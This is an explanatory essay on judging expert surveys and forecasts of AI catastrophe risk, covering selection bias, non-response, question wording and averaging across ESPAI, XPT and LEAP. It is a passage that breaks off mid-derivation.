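# Telling calibrated judgment from political, funding and organisational influence in expert assessments of AI danger

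## What expert assessments of AI danger are, and how they can go wrong

Expert assessments of AI danger are judgments by AI researchers, forecasters or scientific panels about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. Governments use them when writing AI policy, and journalists quote them to show how worried the field is. Many are summarised as one number, the median probability that a group gives to some catastrophe. These numbers differ widely between groups, and a lay reader cannot check any of them directly because the evidence is technical and the event, if it happens, may be decades away.

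*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives recent figures. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute has repeatedly surveyed the same AI experts and superforecasters since 2025. Superforecasters have top records in past forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a year or so. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, polled the AI safety leaders due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

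The usual comparisons are two older exercises, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The research group AI Impacts runs ESPAI, which surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 round. The XPT brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022 to argue over their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results.

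| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow; 10% if it is rapid |
| Summit poll, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |
| ESPAI, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (no date) | 5% |
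| XPT, June–October 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Human extinction because of AI, by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |

These estimates answer different questions. The LEAP outcome could leave nearly nine tenths of humanity alive. The summit question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended the species would count. It also includes disempowerment, a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens. The ESPAI question has no deadline. Estimates are much higher for less severe catastrophes. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or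 $100 billion in losses.

Individual experts' estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

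Wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. In the XPT, both groups answered the same question about AI and extinction, and their medians still differed by a factor of about eight.

### Surveys, panels and reports

In a survey, organisers write to many people, each person answers alone, and the organisers publish the average and the spread. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to its critics in *FAQ* (2025). She says the survey takes about a quarter of an hour and that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

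A forecasting panel has fewer members than a survey and requires more work from each. XPT participants worked from June to October, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. The study of 272 experts falls between a survey and a panel because it used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks.

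Reports present a judgment in prose. Some have authors who speak only for themselves and their institution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote one such report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for RAND, an American research organisation. They had language models draft most of the text, then checked and revised it, and they endorsed no single forecast. Other reports are negotiated. The best-known are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

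A survey can mislead because of who replies, and a panel because of who joins and what they read together. A report can mislead because of what its authors left out or what the governments would not sign.

### Calibration, bias, influence and drift

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so it can't be attributed to a single forecast. Bias is consistent error in one direction, whatever the cause. If the events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen only 5% of the time, the forecaster is biased towards overstatement, but the cause may just be a bad model.

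Influence means any effect of ideology, funding or organisation on the content of an assessment, intended or not. It often produces bias, but two influences can pull in opposite directions and roughly cancel. Drift is change in an assessment over time that new evidence does not explain. A group under constant influence may show no drift, since its answers can be wrong in the same way for years.

Influence can push an assessment towards alarm or reassurance. A charity that works to reduce AI risk raises money more easily when people think the risk is high. A company facing regulation has a motive to play down the danger, though it may also gain from frightening talk that makes its product sound powerful. An academic may keep quiet about extinction for fear of looking foolish, or bring it up because colleagues expect it.

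An influenced judgment may still be true. An employee with shares in an AI laboratory has a reason to call its models safe, but she may also have seen better test results than anyone outside. If she would have called the models safe whatever the results were, her statement gives listeners no information about their safety. Listeners should then keep their earlier beliefs rather than conclude that the models are dangerous.

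### Why a group's answer changes

A group's answer can change because its members have new evidence, different people are answering, the question has changed, or the members have new incentives. Only new evidence gives readers a reason to change their own estimate of the danger.

The causes of a change in expert opinion are hard to separate even in a careful survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The questions were almost identical, but respondents had plenty of new evidence, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pool of respondents had also changed. The organisers invited researchers who had published in six venues, up from two, although Grace and colleagues report that this had no notable effect on opinion. Incentives may have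 changed too, because two widely publicised open letters about AI safety may have made it easier for researchers to voice a short timeline or a serious worry. New evidence is the most plausible main cause. Yet the median answer on extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, despite the large shift in beliefs about the speed of AI progress.

Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of the ESPAI question before the event began. Their median fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a qualification to the question about AI development going "unimpeded", the audience ticked a range where the researchers had typed a number, and more than two years had passed between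 the surveys. Because these differences all occurred together, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

Incentives are the hardest of the four to see from outside. Sarma and colleagues point out that on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, participants with a stake in AI companies may have reason to manipulate prices to shape public expectations of when powerful AI will arrive.

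### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The usual way to check whether a forecaster is calibrated is to wait and compare their probabilities with how often the events happen. This doesn't work for extinction, most obviously because no one would survive to make the comparison.

If AI does not cause human extinction by 2100, that outcome will provide very little evidence about which forecasts were better calibrated. The XPT experts put the risk at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so both groups expected humanity to survive. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.03, the ratio of 99.62% to 97%. Measuring calibration requires many comparable events, and this is only one. The evidence is also biased, because anyone alive to check the forecasts will find that the lower figure did better.

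Someone could in principle score the LEAP forecasts in 2100, because catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors. But that is too late for anyone who has to decide now. The forecasts are also conditional on whether AI progress to 2030 is slow, rapid or something in between, so only those for the scenario that happens can ever be tested.

Nearer events offer limited help in settling disagreements about AI danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and should bring their views closer. The typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow this gap by about 1.2 points.

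### Goldman's novice and the two experts

A reader has to rely on indirect evidence about the experts themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own on the subject that he would trust. Many of the experts' claims are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, so he has to judge the experts instead. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for doing so: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who judge expertise, including those who award degrees), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five are difficult to apply to AI risk.

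A novice who cannot follow an argument's premises can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, and Goldman treats this as a modest sign of superior expertise. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will look more convincing than a real expert who lacks the same skill. Participants in the XPT had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds, so a lay reader should not expect to resolve the disagreement by watching a one-hour debate.

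Agreement looks more solid, but its worth depends on independence. Let H be the claim that AI poses a serious danger. When an expert X asserts H, the novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H is false).

Suppose that ratio is 2 and the novice starts at even odds. He moves to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second expert, equally reliable and independent of X given the facts, takes him to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second expert is just as likely to go along with X when H is false as when H is true, the second ratio is 1 and the novice stays at 67%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and even a thousand of them would leave the novice at 67%. AI forecasters read much of the same work and borrow from it. Sarma and colleagues describe Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when computing power would suffice for human-level AI as the most influential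 framework of its type, and later modellers have updated or extended it. Some of this borrowing is a proper part of science. Levy argues that scientists have to rely on one another constantly, and that an outsider needs real knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herding.

No organisation certifies expertise in the whole subject of AI danger, so it is unclear which credentials should count. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) have published AI research, but the organisers write that, as far as they know, these people have no unusual skill at forecasting. Superforecasters do have that skill, but on short-term questions that are mostly about politics and economics. Whether a dangerous AI system could kill everyone also depends partly on weapons, governments and disease, and neither group is necessarily expert in those.

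Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Checking for interests works best when one expert has an interest and the rival has none. In AI, both sides often have one, and the people closest to the most advanced systems tend to work for the companies that sell them. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again.

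He suggests that track records may be the best source of all. People who know no astronomy cannot now judge a prediction that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check it. An astronomer who is repeatedly right earns their trust. No one can ever check a forecast of extinction in that way. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Experts have no record of predicting it because it has not arrived before. They do have records on smaller questions, but it is unclear how far skill on those carries over.

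Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are sound and that people use them, but concludes that they only extend trust from sources a person already relies on to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply the criteria and stay wrong. This is a serious objection to any method for picking the right expert, and it applies most strongly to judgments about whether experts are independent or share a bias. It applies less to facts that a patient outsider can look up, such as how many people answered a survey, how the question was worded and who paid. A reader can use these facts to judge which way a figure may lean, and sometimes by how much, but not to work out the true probability of catastrophe.

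### The order of the checks

When two groups of experts give different assessments, it makes sense to check first who was invited and who answered, because selection effects can produce a large gap even if nobody slanted their answers. The next thing to check is the exact question each group was asked. The published methods are usually enough to check both, and influence need only explain whatever gap remains.

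The reader then looks at money and employers, followed by ideology and group loyalty, which are less well documented. Scores on forecasts that have already resolved provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a group has answered the same question several times, the reader can check whether its answers have drifted. For official assessments, the reader also looks for the signs of political pressure that intelligence analysts have learned to recognise, and compares the panel's procedures with those of the IPCC. The reader should decide how far to adjust the published figure, and in which direction, only after completing all these checks.

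## Check who was asked and who answered

The headline of an expert survey usually describes a large group, such as AI researchers, but the figures come only from the people who answered. The two can differ because of selection effects, distortions that arise from who becomes an expert, who gets an invitation and who replies. To look for them, a reader needs five facts from the organisers' account of their methods:

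1. The population: whom the organisers tried to reach, and by what rule they chose them.
2. The invitation: what it revealed about the subject, who signed it and what it offered.
3. The response rate: the number of people who answered, divided by the number of invitations that arrived.
4. The drop-outs: how many people began and stopped, and at which questions.
5. The non-respondents: whether the organisers compared them with the respondents, or went back to them for answers.

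The main danger is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. If people replied at random, 2,778 answers would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about two points. But if their opinions affect whether they reply, the error can be far larger, and collecting more answers in the same way won't reduce it.

### The ESPAI survey of 2023

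ESPAI is a good first case because its organisers have published so much about their methods. The 2023 round is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Grace wrote in 2025 that its results were coming soon, but they do not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Because the researchers selected people by where and when they had published, nobody's opinions about AI affected whether they received an invitation.

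The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, with links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed more. In 2022 Grace had sent versions with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group associated with concern about AI. The response rates were similar, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

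The organisers also offered each respondent $50, which matters because payment attracts people who have no interest in the subject. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers first tested payment on two random groups of 1,003 people, offering money to only one, and extended the offer to everyone when that group answered at a higher rate. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

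About 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the missing people were the least worried ones. The true medians on the two sets of extinction questions would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. The 2022 round is more exposed to this kind of bias, since Grace and colleagues report that only 73% of its respondents finished.

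To study the non-respondents, the organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

These imbalances probably had little effect on the headline number. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so a higher response rate from that group would have pushed the overall figure up. The effect of seniority is less clear. AI Impacts reports that 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave a 5% or greater chance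 to an "extremely bad" outcome, close to the 57.8% for all respondents. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%.

The comparison covers only what public records contain, such as employer, sex and citations, and those records don't include what the other 85% think about the danger of AI.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and half of the respondents give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction. That half makes up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share of invitees with this view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents share it, to 92.5% (7.5% + 85%), if they all do. In general, with response rate r and observed share s, the true share lies between rs and rs + (1 − r). We can't narrow this range from the survey without an assumption about the non-respondents.

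A more useful calculation asks how strongly opinion would have to affect the decision to answer. Let p be the true share of worried people, and suppose that they answer k times as often as the others. The share of worried people among respondents is then

s = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s)).

The ratio k is the response rate among worried people divided by the rate among everyone else. When k is 1, the survey is accurate. If 50% of respondents are worried, the true share is 33% at k = 2 and 25% at k = 3. With an overall response rate of 15%, k = 2 means that 22.5% of worried people and 11.25% of the rest answered. At k = 3 the rates are 30% and 10%, and neither pair seems implausible.

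In ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. With this adjustment, that share falls below half once k passes about 1.4, so a fairly mild imbalance would bring the field's true median on that question below 5%. But 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and that share is still 17% at k = 3. For it to fall to 10%, k would have to be about 5.5, meaning that 57% of these more worried researchers answered a vague email but only 10% of their colleagues did, which is hard to believe. The exact median is therefore sensitive to who responded, but a sizeable minority of researchers almost certainly puts the risk at 10% or more.

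### What is known about the people who stay silent

The organisers' strongest evidence that k is small comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. The organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace looked only at those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the topic had at most come up in conversation a few times. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Someone who has hardly thought about a danger is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest of theirs, so a large bloc of campaigners is unlikely.

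This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5%, but weaker evidence about people who stayed away. A researcher who considers talk of superhuman machines silly may have thought very little about it and may also delete the email, and so would be missing even from the low-thought group. The vague invitation limits this problem, because recipients would have found little to object to unless they recognised the organisers or opened the questions. Grace estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

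Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a higher median, 9%. Thinking about it may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Their preprint also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. These figures don't fit the 38% reported for the whole survey, because almost nobody in the middle group could then have given more than 10%, so the medians are the safer comparison.

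A more direct method is to go back to the people who did not answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe an attempt to do this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They had polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would match people in most professions and what the results would be. They worried that sceptics would refuse to take part, and at least one did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

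Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected a later date, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. The three were also the easiest of the 28 to persuade, so they may not represent the other 25, and the comparison covered only expected dates, not views on danger.

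In 2024 the ESPAI organisers added a link that let people quickly say why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. From these few replies, Grace infers that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, although she thinks this unlikely. So some sceptics do refuse on principle, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

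### Other surveys and their response rates

Grace defends ESPAI partly by comparing it with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. According to Grace, O'Donovan's team chose the survey population in a way that outsiders cannot follow, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace is comparing her own work with a competitor's, so a careful reader would check these points against the other team's account. If she is right, the selection and exclusions deserve more attention than the difference between that survey's 4% response rate and ESPAI's 15%, because both rates are too low to support firm conclusions without further assumptions.

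Surveys tend to get their highest response rates from people who already care about the subject. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists a survey of researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in which 75 of 135 people answered. Müller and Bostrom got their highest response rate, 65%, from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that they had organised or hosted, and their lowest, 10%, from members of the Greek association for AI.

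The table applies the first calculation to several exercises.

| Exercise | Answers | Response rate | True share among those invited, if half of respondents hold a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | 4% | 2–98% |
| LEAP, 2025 | 280 | 7% | 3.5–96.5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 7.5–92.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 14.5–85.5% |
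| Safety and governance researchers | 75 | 56% | 28–72% |
| Müller and Bostrom, general-intelligence conferences | 72 | 65% | 32.5–67.5% |

The groups with the narrowest ranges are the least representative of AI researchers in general. A high response rate makes a survey a better guide to the views of the people invited, but it can't correct for an invitation list that leaves out most of the field.

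Combining the groups adds a further distortion. On average, attendees of the general-intelligence conference gave a 24% chance of an existential catastrophe if human-level machines arrive. The average was 18% among attendees of the philosophy conference, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom report 18% for everyone together, but attendees of the general-intelligence conference supplied 72 of the 170 responses, although they were only about a fifth of the people invited. Weighting each group by its number of invitations lowers the average to about 12%.

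### Recruiting a panel

Panels take more work than surveys, so their organisers usually choose people individually. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists, and staff at AI companies and policy institutes. When too few people joined, they extended the lists to 4,013 names in all. Of these, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was about 11% among the policy experts and 3.5% among people from industry.

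The organisers also let invitees recommend others, which brought in 172 more names and probably explains why the full panel has 339 experts. People tend to recommend those they know, and acquaintances often think alike. Each expert earns up to $2,000 a year for taking part, but 23% fewer completed the second survey than the first. The number then nearly levelled off.

LEAP's organisers did something rare and measured a form of selection related to belief. They checked who had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat. Their definition was deliberately broad and took in anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. About 14% of the original invitees had such ties, compared with 28% of respondents. In the terms of the earlier formula, people with these ties were over-represented by a factor k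 of about 2.4:

(0.28 ÷ 0.72) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 2.4.

Some of that may come from the longer lists and the recommendations rather than from a greater willingness to answer. The figure also does not carry over directly to ESPAI, whose invitation did not reveal the subject and asked for 15 minutes rather than a year's commitment. But the figure shows that values of k between 2 and 3 occur among AI experts.

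Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by weighting the answers, counting some people's more heavily than others' so that the panel matched the invitation list on age, sex, employer and similar traits. This cut the share with Effective Altruism ties from 28% to 12%, and the panel's results hardly changed. That is reassuring for the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, science and the adoption of AI, but less so for the panel's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, where people with these ties are more likely to differ from the rest. If they gave an average of 30% and everyone else 10%, halving their share from 28% to 14% would lower the panel's average from 15.6% to 12.8%. Weighting also corrects only for differences between groups. If more worried economists with no such ties are keener to join than less worried ones, the weights will not remove the effect.

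The XPT was smaller. Grace and colleagues report that it had 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 on existential risk in general. The AI experts' median was 3%, but there were so few of them that its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%. This slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. These intervals account for chance in who was on the panel, but not for bias in how the organisers recruited them.

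Before the XPT's results came out, AI Impacts noted that the tournament's organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman, later a co-author of the ESPAI paper, to take part as an AI expert, although he was not one. This suggests that the organisers' test of expertise was loose, though one mistaken invitation does not show that the panel was full of non-experts. The choice of experts also affected the median estimate even within this one tournament, which was 4.75% among the 15 specialists in existential risk and 2% among the nuclear and biological experts.

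The February 2026 poll of AI safety leaders is the clearest case of selection by belief. The summit's organisers invited people for their prominent work on existential risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is negligible. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI. The organisers cautioned that the group was self-selected. The 25% figure fairly represents what people who work on existential risk believe, but a journalist who attributes it to "AI experts" is describing a different group.

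## Check what was asked and how it was reported

An organiser's outlook can shape a survey's result even if every respondent answers honestly, because the organiser chooses the question, the answer format and which results to publicise. To see the effect of these choices, a reader needs the exact question, the full results and the headline claim, which may appear in an abstract, a blog post or a news story. The reader can then ask whether another reasonable wording would have produced a different answer, and whether the headline claim matches the question people answered.

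### How much wording can change an answer

ESPAI provides good evidence on how wording affects answers because its organisers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. Apart from chance, any gap between the groups' answers must come from the versions they saw.

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was to have happened by each one. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance on machines outdoing people at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers with equal weight. Earlier rounds of the survey showed the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues do not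 know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

They found an even larger gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. The change from "tasks" to "occupations" may not explain all of it. Respondents who saw the occupations version first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

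A writer could accurately quote the survey's 2047 date to make AI seem close or its 2116 date to make it seem remote. Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract. The 69-year gap between them is about five times the 13-year shift in the tasks date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing dates from surveys with different wordings is close to useless. Comparing answers to the same wording over time is more informative, and both dates moved earlier between those two surveys. Most surveys use only one wording, so readers cannot measure its effect.

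Wording also affected the answers about extinction, though less. Each respondent saw one of the first three versions in this table, and nearly all also answered the fourth question.

| What ESPAI asked about in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
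| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the overall median, as it had been in 2022. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. An organiser who asked only about loss of control would have reported a headline figure twice as high.

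### Medians, means and round numbers

The table also shows that the choice of average can matter more than the wording of the question. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%, because the two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the total. The median and mean for ESPAI's main extinction question were almost the same as these.

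The median and the mean are both valid averages. The median describes a typical researcher, and a few extreme answers barely affect it. The mean is the probability a reader would reach by treating every respondent as equally likely to be right, but a handful of people who type 90% without much thought can raise it a lot. Reporting only one of them hides how far respondents disagree. The most common answer can differ from both. In an earlier survey of Americans that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

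The median across all ESPAI respondents has been 5% or 10% on every version of these questions since 2016. This suggests that many people choose from a short list of round numbers, and that they often use 5% to mean something like "unlikely, but worth taking seriously". If so, we can learn very little from the difference between a median of 3% in one study and 5% in another.

When many people give the same round answer, the median can also hide a change of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median did not change. A headline could accurately report either a fall in concern or no change. Rounding also tends to narrow the confidence interval around the median, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT pointed out, so the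 median can look more precise than it is.

The share of respondents who answered "at least 10%" can differ from the share who answered "more than 10%". In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a chance greater than 10%, but their chart gives the same figures for answers of 10% or higher. Only the chart can be right, because if more than half of respondents to any version of the question had answered above 10%, its median would also be above 10%, and no version has a median that high.

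Round answers can also be a sign of confusion. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much money, computing power or other inputs. They got more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

### Very small probabilities

The XPT's organisers found a far larger effect when they surveyed several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When people first answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning,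 and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, which are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The organisers had changed both the answer format and the examples shown, so it is unclear which caused the fall. Percentages may steer people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of rare events may steer them towards tiny probabilities. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

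Examples can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a known figure in the same way.

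It is not known how much this affects experts. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still cut their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

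Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny chance. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and above are even harder to read as tiny chances. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers, even though they had probably come across other rare events.

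These are good arguments, but they rely on the assumption that people who think a risk is very low will choose the lowest numbers available. Karger gives the counterexample of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she leaned towards optimism about the risk of human extinction from AI, and put the chance at about 15%. However, the XPT superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so at least some forecasters use fractions of a percent without being given a different format. The format problem is therefore a reason to distrust the exact size of low estimates, especially from the public, but it does not show that researchers' real estimates are thousands of times lower.

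Merely asking about a danger may raise estimates of its probability. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes research finding that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked about them.

How a probability is written also affects how large it seems to readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests writing chances below 1% as counts out of a fixed total. In that form, the XPT medians for extinction from AI would be about 4 in 1,000 for superforecasters and 30 in 1,000 for AI experts.

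### The LEAP question about the speed of progress

In 2025 a wording problem changed the meaning of one of LEAP's most quoted results. The panel's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant. The organisers asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

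In the first version of their report (November 2025), Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement made the stronger claim that there was a 23% chance of the scenario itself.

But a forecast of how many people will choose an option is not a probability that the option is correct. Let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that she expects to choose it even if progress is not. The share she should expect overall is

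s = pa + (1 − p)b.

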